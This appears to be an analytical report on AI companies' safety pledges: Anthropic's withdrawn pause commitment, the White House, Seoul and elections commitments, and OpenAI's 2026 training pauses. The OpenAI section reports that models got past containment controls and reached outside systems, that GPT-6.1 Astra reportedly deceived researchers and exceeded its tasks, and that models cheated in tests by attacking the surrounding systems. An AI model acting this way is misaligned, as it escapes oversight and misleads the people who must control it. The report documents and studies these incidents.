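The collective action argument cannot by itself explain why Anthropic had to remove the pledge in February 2026. Since version 2.0, the company had been free to relax its safeguards if a less careful rival was catching up, so it was already protected against the outcome it feared. Karnofsky accepts that waiting until Anthropic needed this escape clause would not obviously have been wrong. He preferred to act early mainly because teams were already planning around standards he considered unachievable. The case for removing the pledge therefore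 rests largely on those practical problems and on the incentive to be honest.

### Was the pledge ever binding?

Karnofsky acknowledges in his essay that some people would be upset to lose the sense that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or committing itself in a way it could not undo. He says Anthropic was always able to revise the policy and always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

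The texts support both sides. The escape clause was there from the beginning, though it was very narrow at first, and the policy had a procedure for amendments. Yet the summary of version 2.2 described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards, in a sentence that didn't mention competitors. The introduction to the current version is even less helpful to Karnofsky's case, because Anthropic describes its old promise there as one it made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

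Anthropic staff reportedly went further than the texts when speaking to outsiders. One critic wrote that employees had said explicitly, more than a dozen times, that the policy bound the company in advance. The subject came up because the critic believed Anthropic had already broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. The employees replied that the scaling policy, unlike that promise, was an explicit commitment, and that the critic should hold the company to it. According to the critic, nobody said that it depended on other companies doing the same.

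Another critic said people had made career decisions based on the pledge. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom. Most of these conversations have no public record, so their number and wording are uncertain. Williams and Freund, who have less at stake, also conclude that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it.

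Some critics go further and say that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. They are right by the strict definition in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, since Anthropic faced no penalty beyond lost trust. But a promise the company can revise still protects safeguards against neglect, because employees can point to it when another department wants to skip one, and changing it requires a board decision and a public notice. It gives much less protection when the leadership decides that keeping the promise would be a mistake, and a pause commitment matters only when keeping it requires a large sacrifice.

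In February 2026, Anthropic amended its policy rather than using the escape clause, which outsiders had been reading for two years. The clause would have required Anthropic to identify a rival that was ahead or catching up with weaker safeguards, and to make its case to the US government. Amending the policy required neither, so it was a less restricted way out of the pledge.

### What Anthropic delivered and what it withdrew

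The ASL-3 safeguards are the clearest success. Anthropic activated them in May 2025 and has kept them since. They include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help with weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have become so resistant to "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get round such controls, without something like the policy. The written standard gave a common goal to many departments that had other priorities, including the product, customer and partnership teams.

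He is less positive about security. The policy led to more investment, but people disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some read it as achievable but not very ambitious, while others thought it asked for more than was reasonably achievable. The May 2025 amendment moved the standard closer to the easier reading. He is also unsure whether the resistance to jailbreaks was worth the effort.

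Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and it concerns whether the company put the safeguards in place, not whether they reduced the risk.

Anthropic never tried the pause, so the pause itself can't be said to have failed. Anthropic predicted that pausing alone would do harm, which may be correct but is untested. The pledge is best described as withdrawn by open revision. Critics noted that Anthropic's leaders stood to gain a great deal from a share offering. That gives them a motive to avoid a long pause, but it doesn't show that the motive was decisive.

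Anthropic made the revision openly but could have described it more plainly. It published the new text with a long explanation, and said it was separating its own plans from its advice to the industry, but the word "pause" does not appear in the announcement. The policy's list of changes describes what Anthropic altered in most versions, but the entry for version 3.0 describes the document as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement. Karnofsky states directly that the biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause, but he does so in an essay that presents only his own views.

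The Roadmap and Risk Reports replace part of what Anthropic withdrew. Anthropic wants the Roadmap to push its staff towards difficult goals, as the ASL-3 deadline did. It has met some of them. By April 2026 it had launched its planned research projects on unconventional forms of security. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, almost three months early. The system was meant to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for finding jailbreaks, and the company compared it with reward programmes run between April and September.

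Those results are useful, but Anthropic chose the goals and assessed its own progress toward them. Neither document requires the company to stop if the risk is too high.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

The new policy had its first hard test in August 2026, when Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report. The question was whether AI had begun to speed up AI research dramatically. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. Automated research must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even faster progress.

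"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together make a ninefold improvement. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, so the threshold is an 81-fold improvement in one year, not an 18-fold one.

Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic reported its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

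METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report with access to the unredacted version. It calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, which in Anthropic's example would be roughly a 76-fold improvement in a year. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

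The review counts in favour of the new policy. Anthropic wasn't obliged to seek a review, because it had not concluded that any of its models was "highly capable", and METR was able to disagree with it in public. METR worked with Karnofsky on the original idea of scaling policies in 2023, so it is not a complete outsider, but it still criticised the report. The review came out on 5 November, more than two months after the report, which is slow for a technology that changes this quickly.

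Anthropic had removed the pause partly so that it could describe risks frankly, but METR found that the company's public account made the acceleration look smaller than its private one did. Redactions may explain some of the gap, because Anthropic was withholding details that could help its competitors.

Anthropic had also changed the definition on 8 July, a week before METR's date. It clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was much faster than it would have been without AI. This makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration. But as in May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic adjusted a standard shortly before measuring itself against it, so outsiders have reason to give its results less weight.

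### The share offering and the delay that followed

Anthropic changed its assessment in the weeks before its shares began trading publicly on 19 November. Zinner traced the change through three versions of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and said that it might "imminently" meet the research threshold. On 10 November it said it had decided that the threshold was met. It based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything it had seen in current models.

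Under the old policy, this decision could have triggered a pause. The new threshold is close to one in version 2.2 that called for security against state-backed thieves, which Anthropic had said in February might be impossible for one company to achieve. So Anthropic gave up the pledge less than nine months before announcing that it had reached roughly the point where the pledge would have been hardest to keep. A pause was not certain under the old policy, because the old threshold applied to what a particular model could do, and Anthropic could still have used its escape clause.

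The announcement also somewhat supports the claim that lower stakes make a company more candid. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on forecasts, without waiting for proof. But it did so in a legal filing, where misleading investors can be costly, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The filing does not identify the future models or give the size of the expected acceleration, and METR could not disclose some of the forecasts it had seen.

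It is unclear how much the decision obliges Anthropic to do. The policy's plans for this threshold include detailed records of AI development, AI systems that search those records for threats, and ambitious security research. But the requirement for an outside review and the commitment to delay when Anthropic is ahead both depend on a "highly capable" model. Anthropic said on 9 November that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, so on a literal reading the company has met it even though none of its models has.

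On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nevertheless delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He explained that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it began, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). After training a model that advances the frontier, it will try waiting 14 days before using it for research on more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

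These steps resemble what the 2023 policy would have required, so they complicate the arguments of both sides. They show that Anthropic could slow down alone, for safety reasons, without a promise requiring it to. They also weaken the claim that competition prevents any company from doing so. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, yet Anthropic's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Six weeks is still far short of the years that Karnofsky thought the highest security standards might take.

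Critics disagreed about how much the delay would help. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, stressed that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but not enough. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. It wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for that agreement.

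*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". In the essay, he also wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI altogether if it ever came to believe it could not do so safely. This pledge is broader than the 2023 promise, but it sets no threshold or test, and only Anthropic can know what it believes.

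## Pledges made to governments in Washington and Seoul

When a company makes a promise to a government, officials can ask what became of it and threaten to regulate companies that ignore it. They can also lose office or take up other priorities. AI companies made their best-known pledges to governments in 2023 and 2024, when Washington, London and Seoul were all emphasising safety, but much of that emphasis had gone by early 2025.

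### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet grouped the commitments under safety, security and trust. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces it in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

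The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House created no way to monitor them. At first they covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so they would have required nothing of a company that stayed behind the leaders. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Those terms did not depend on who was president, so the commitments still applied after Joe Biden's presidency ended in January 2025. However, the officials who had promised to remind companies of them were no longer in office.

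Anthropic then deleted the Biden-era commitments from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), which credited the discovery to the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company still intended to honour them. Seven months later, Wang and colleagues published their study of the White House commitments, in which they nonetheless praised Anthropic for a web page that listed each commitment beside the actions the company had taken.

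Anthropic still publishes a page of this kind. The July 2026 version links practices such as outside testing to other pledges, including the Seoul commitments and a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. This looks more like an unannounced edit than abandonment, although the evidence that the practices continue comes from Anthropic itself.

### Scores for sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the White House's wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

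Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They accepted only documents that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or news reports.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
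| Red-teaming | Have insiders and outsiders probe models for dangers before release | 35% | 6 |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Model-weight security | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | 23% | 10 |
| Third-party reporting | Encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses | 34% | 8 |
| Watermarking | Help users to tell when AI made a picture or recording | 92% | 1 |
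| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | Study harms such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% | 0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% | 5 |

The published abstract gives a lower figure for model-weight security, 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. The six-point difference is entirely due to Palantir, a data-analysis company, which receives credit for all three security indicators in the study's detailed table but for none in its text. The abstract also gives an overall average of 52%, while the scores in the table average 53%.

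The highest average, for watermarking, is also misleading. Many companies got full marks because they make no audio or visual models, so the promise did not apply to them. The seven that do make such models averaged 84%. Security was scored more strictly. Some signatories largely do not develop models and have few weights to protect, but they still scored zero if they published nothing about protecting them.

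The companies that signed first generally scored highest.

| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

These scores come from the study's indicator table. The study's text gives figures that differ by a few points for several companies, including 83% each for Anthropic and Microsoft. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, but the September signatories had fifteen, so lack of time is a poor excuse for them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.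 They are also among the largest AI developers, so membership may have had little effect on their scores.

Some of the individual indicators are more revealing than the averages. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which helps market them, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. OpenAI had the highest overall score, but only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

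### Broken promises and undocumented ones

Because the researchers relied on public documents, each score mixes two things:

score = share of promises kept × share of kept promises that the company documents

A score of 17% could mean that companies kept every promise about model weights but documented only a sixth of them, that they kept only a sixth and documented all of those, or something in between. Companies might keep a promise without documenting it because a detailed description of their defences can help a thief.

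Public reporting is the one category where the second factor is always 1, because a company that promises to publish something and doesn't has broken its promise. That makes the 64% average for public reporting the most informative number in the table. It implies that companies delivered only about two-thirds of what they had promised, even where outsiders could easily check.

The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave companies points for constructive steps even when the companies were doing other things that undermined those steps. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The rubric also cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise, since the company may already have been running the same tests.

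The study also measured compliance only once, so the average of 52% at the end of 2024 could follow a rise from 30% or a fall from 75%. The evidence stops three weeks before the change of administration, so it provides a baseline for judging whether companies did less afterwards but does not show whether they did. Individual scores can also go out of date quickly. Google was one of the five companies credited with reporting safety evaluations, only months before the dispute over its Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

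### The Seoul commitments

The second set of pledges was more demanding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Unlike the White House's signatories, these companies came from Asia, Europe and the Middle East as well as North America. The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists eight duties.

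1. Assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and monitor how close each model is to them.
3. Explain how the company will choose safeguards and put them in place to keep risks within the thresholds.
4. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if the remaining risk would stay below it.
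5. Keep investing in the ability to do all of this.
6. Assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to the work.
7. Tell the public how the company is carrying out these duties, except where this would increase risk or disclose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
8. Explain what part outsiders, such as governments and academics, play in checking the company's work.

Each company also had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This gave outsiders something to check on a set date, which the White House commitments had not done.

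The fourth duty includes a pause commitment. Companies promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitment has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. But the text has a more general way out, because companies may change how they meet any of the duties if they announce the change and give their reasons.

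Companies may therefore revise their safety rules openly, but revising them silently is a breach. Zhu's finding that companies' own accounts missed 30% of the material changes to these rules is evidence that they did not keep their pledge, at least for the Seoul signatories among them. Revisions are frequent enough for this to matter. METR's index of frameworks, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone.

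Critics said Google broke its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Whether it did also depends on the wording. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and to report publicly on its capabilities and limitations, but neither the Seoul text nor the White House fact sheet gives a deadline for the report. Google could therefore have assessed the risks on time, published the report after the release and still complied with the wording of both pledges. The critics' reading fits the purpose of the pledges better, because people can't use a safety report to decide whether to trust a model if the report comes out after they have started using it.

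### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined after the summit, making twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* recorded what each had published by December 2025.

| What the company published | Signed at Seoul | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| A narrower document | IBM, Samsung | None |
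| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance but did not include a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document concerns AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework sixteen months after the deadline. The institute does not cover the other four companies.

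Just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test by checking whether companies had publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. It found that ten of the original sixteen had not. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, summarises the same tracker as showing that six companies met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. Both counts differ from METR's mainly because METR lists every existing framework, regardless of quality.

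xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, illustrates the difference. It had a framework to show in February 2025, but METR (2025) was still listing it as a draft in March. The final version came out in August, six months after the Seoul deadline. In July, between the two versions, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that would normally report safety results, despite having committed to share evaluation results.

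*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft, and that the final version left those thresholds out. Removing them just after Grok 4 had passed them raises the suspicion that xAI did so because of the model, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counts xAI among the companies with capability thresholds because the final text describes thresholds and metrics that xAI "may utilize", though that wording leaves xAI free not to use them.

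### How complete the frameworks are

The fourth Seoul duty covers both development and deployment, so a framework should include conditions for halting each. METR's comparison of twelve frameworks allows a rough check. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment, and Cohere had neither. By the end of 2025, then, six of the twenty signatories had fully written down the most important part of the promise.

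Four of those six, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have since retreated from it. According to the Future of Life Institute, some cited conditions that depend on what competitors do, which the Seoul text does not provide for. Google had already warned, in the framework it published shortly before the deadline, that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

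In the most detailed assessment of the twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored each against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, but SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, had helped to write G42's framework.

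Those scores are low partly because the standard is high. The researchers call it aspirational, and aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. A more realistic benchmark is what AI companies already do. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them, and companies could improve that without a scientific breakthrough.

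Under the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks relied on undefined words such as "severe" and "acceptable". In its framework, which counts as one of the twelve published, Cohere focuses on problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs and explicitly rejects some of the catastrophic risks that the pledge was meant to address.

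Like the White House study, this assessment covers what companies wrote, and they may do more or less than they write down, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a company is careless. It also scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. The institute based Anthropic's status on the company's own answers to a survey.

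### From safety to action and impact

The governments' priorities were changing while these deadlines passed. The first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* recounts that Britain and the United States used the meeting to announce AI safety institutes, government bodies that would build expertise in AI safety. The Seoul meeting six months later dropped "safety" from its title and, according to the law firm Freshfields, gave safety the same prominence as innovation and inclusivity. Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later.

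In the Seoul pledge, companies had promised to deliver their frameworks in time for the Paris summit, but the summit's hosts chose a different theme, and the pledge gave nobody the job of checking the frameworks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, complained that governments had become too relaxed, calling the summit a "missed opportunity" and asking for more urgency.

Both safety institutes also changed their names in 2025, Britain's to the AI Security Institute and the American one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names signal different priorities, but Anthropic lists both bodies, under those names, among the organisations that have tested its models. The White House study based one of its rarest points, for sharing information with government, on that testing. At least some of the institutes' work therefore continued after the change of administration, so the renaming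 is closer to replacement than to withdrawal.

### Whether compliance followed the politics

The companies' compliance was already weak before the governments lost interest, so that loss of interest doesn't explain their poor record. Companies averaged 52% on the White House commitments in the last weeks of the administration that had asked for them. The Seoul signatories had almost nine months to write a framework before the Paris summit, and Biden was still president for most of that time.

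The signatories' nationalities also suggest that the change of president was not the main reason some companies did not deliver. If it had been, American companies should have done worse than the rest. Eleven of the twenty Seoul signatories are American, and nine of those published a framework. Of the other nine, only Cohere, G42 and Naver did. The American companies did better partly because they include most of the largest developers, which have more staff to write such documents and more people watching them.

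The later record is mixed. Twelve frameworks had been published by March 2025 and the total was the same that December, so no company that had missed the deadline caught up. In the same period, xAI and Meta took "meaningful steps" towards structured frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index. In the July 2026 edition, the institute lowered the overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek, raised Meta's and left three others unchanged. Those grades are only a loose guide to compliance, because they cover much more than the government pledges and the institute had added two indicators.

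The promises have deteriorated most clearly in their content, especially the promises to pause. The change in politics probably played a part. Anthropic cited politicians' growing concern with competitiveness as one reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. But it had already widened its escape clause in October 2024, under the old administration and only five months after Seoul, so politics can't be the whole explanation. Competition between the companies would have pushed them to weaken their promises under any president.

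Most likely, companies fell short of their pledges from the beginning, and weakening the pledges then became easier under a less interested sponsor. Repeating the White House study with the same 30 indicators would test this. If scores had stayed level or risen since 2024, the loss of the sponsor would look less important. A sharp fall among American companies, without a similar fall elsewhere, would suggest that it mattered a good deal. The scores would not show whether the promised tests and safeguards made models safer, which neither set of pledges required anyone to measure.

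By 2026, some companies also had a legal reason to comply. The Future of Life Institute notes that five of them published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Improvements since 2025 may therefore be due more to these laws than to the pledges the companies made in Seoul.

### The elections accord

An agreement about the 2024 elections is a useful contrast because it concerned specific events and no government had to maintain it for years. In February 2024, at a security conference in Munich, 27 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, promised to limit deceptive AI-generated election content. Their eight commitments included detecting and labeling such content, educating voters and reporting publicly on their progress.

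In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, a US policy institute that had welcomed the accord, looked at three occasions when companies could report what they had done.

| Who asked | When | How many companies responded |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Warner, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee | May 2024 | 85% |
| The accord's own website | September 2024 | Less than half |
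| The Brennan Center | December 2024 | 12 of 27, or 44% |

Only six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Across the three occasions, companies that answered addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments on average. The answers also varied in quality. Google gave Warner details such as a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund, while X said its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation without explaining what those teams did.

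The Brennan Center accepted every answer without checking it, because the accord neither set agreed measures of progress nor provided for outsiders to verify the companies' claims. For most of the commitments, a company's silence is as ambiguous as it was in the White House study. But the companies had also promised transparency, so those that reported nothing failed to keep at least that promise.

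Participation had already dropped by September, before the American vote, so a loss of interest after the elections may explain the December response rate but not the earlier decline. The person asking also changed. The chair of a Senate committee can summon executives to a hearing, whereas a research institute can only publish their failure to reply. Because the three requests differed in both date and authority, it is impossible to tell how much each factor contributed.

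The accord's narrow purpose makes it easier to judge in one respect. A company could stop the work after the 2024 elections without abandoning its promise, because the elections it was meant to protect were over. Companies cannot make that argument about the White House and Seoul pledges, which concern risks that are still growing. The accord's outcome is no easier to interpret, though. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of a major election, which could mean that the companies' efforts helped or that the danger in 2024 was smaller than people had feared.

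## OpenAI's training pauses and the industry's slowdown pledges of 2026

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised that in extreme cases they would not develop a model at all. In 2026 OpenAI paused training on its most advanced models in the summer and again in September, and it held back a model it had planned to release in October. Before each pause, OpenAI's models had got past its containment controls and reached outside systems. OpenAI had a written rule about when to stop, so the pauses are a good test of whether such a rule has any effect.

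### The rules OpenAI had written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) sets two thresholds for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

| | High | Critical |
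|---|---|---|
| General meaning | The model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm | The model brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, with no ready precedent |
| Cybersecurity example | It can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help |
| OpenAI's duty | Have security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release | Have adequate safeguards during development too, and "halt further development" until it has specified what they must be |

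The halt rule is a pause commitment, but OpenAI did not fully specify it. The framework has a long appendix of safeguards for High models but no equivalent for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. Anthropic had relied on a similar expectation when it left its higher safety levels undefined.

The Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that oversees the framework, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Under the framework, only the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions, and it has a committee to review them.

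The framework also has an escape clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

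This is narrower than the escape clause Anthropic adopted in 2024, which applied even if a rival was only about to reach a threshold. But the promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival's offers little protection if the rival has none, since almost any safeguard would qualify. The main protection is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its August announcements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* pointed out that OpenAI disclosed its first pause only days after Anthropic had said in its August risk report that it did not need to pause. A company looking for a reason to keep training could have used Anthropic's statement to justify doing so.

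### What OpenAI stopped, and when

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume case by case |
| July or August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its next model, Astra, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
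| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| Early September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |
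| By mid-November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 18 November | Published rules for moving a model from training to release |

None of these pauses stopped all of OpenAI's work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was continuing smaller training runs, partly to collect evidence about the models' behaviour, while the largest run was on hold. The September pause did not affect ChatGPT or OpenAI's other public services, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI also launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, around the same time.

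News outlets disagreed about what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press called it a delay (Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* called it a decision not to release. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, wrote that the company had cancelled an October launch because the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had a successor on sale by mid-November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks for a better Astra.

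The decision is still some of the best evidence that safety staff at OpenAI can affect a release. Beaumont reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. She did not say who made the final decision or whether the product teams had wanted to go ahead.

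### A rulebook under revision

OpenAI was rewriting the framework while applying it. Axios noted that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were theoretical. On 18 August OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and at the end of September it was still working out how to codify its new practices. It therefore rated a model Critical before making the update it had expected to make first.

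It is hard to tell whether OpenAI obeyed the halt rule. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) found only that the company could not rule out the Critical level. On a literal reading, the duty to halt began when OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. But in the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient, which ended the formal duty to halt.

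A more generous reading is that OpenAI was right to act early and used the intervening weeks to work out the missing standard. The framework does call for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. But some Astra training continued throughout August under stricter controls, which outsiders could not compare with a published Critical standard because the framework didn't contain one.

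OpenAI did publish some test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models were given very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

These are large improvements on OpenAI's own tests, but they don't show how much the pause contributed, because Astra was also trained with new methods that OpenAI had been developing for some time. The second incident happened 23 days after the big training run restarted, which suggests the summer's repairs were incomplete.

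### What caused the pauses

There are four plausible causes, and each would have left somewhat different traces.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule | Work stops when a model reaches a threshold, and mainly on that model | Fits the restrictions on Astra in August, but not the September pause |
| The incidents | Work stops soon after an incident, whatever the model's rating, and resumes after repairs | Fits both pauses |
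| Public scrutiny | OpenAI stops when criticism is at its height and announces it at once | Criticism was intense, but OpenAI disclosed both pauses late |
| Commercial interest | OpenAI stops when stopping is cheap, and spares its products | Products kept running, but OpenAI reported great cost and delay |

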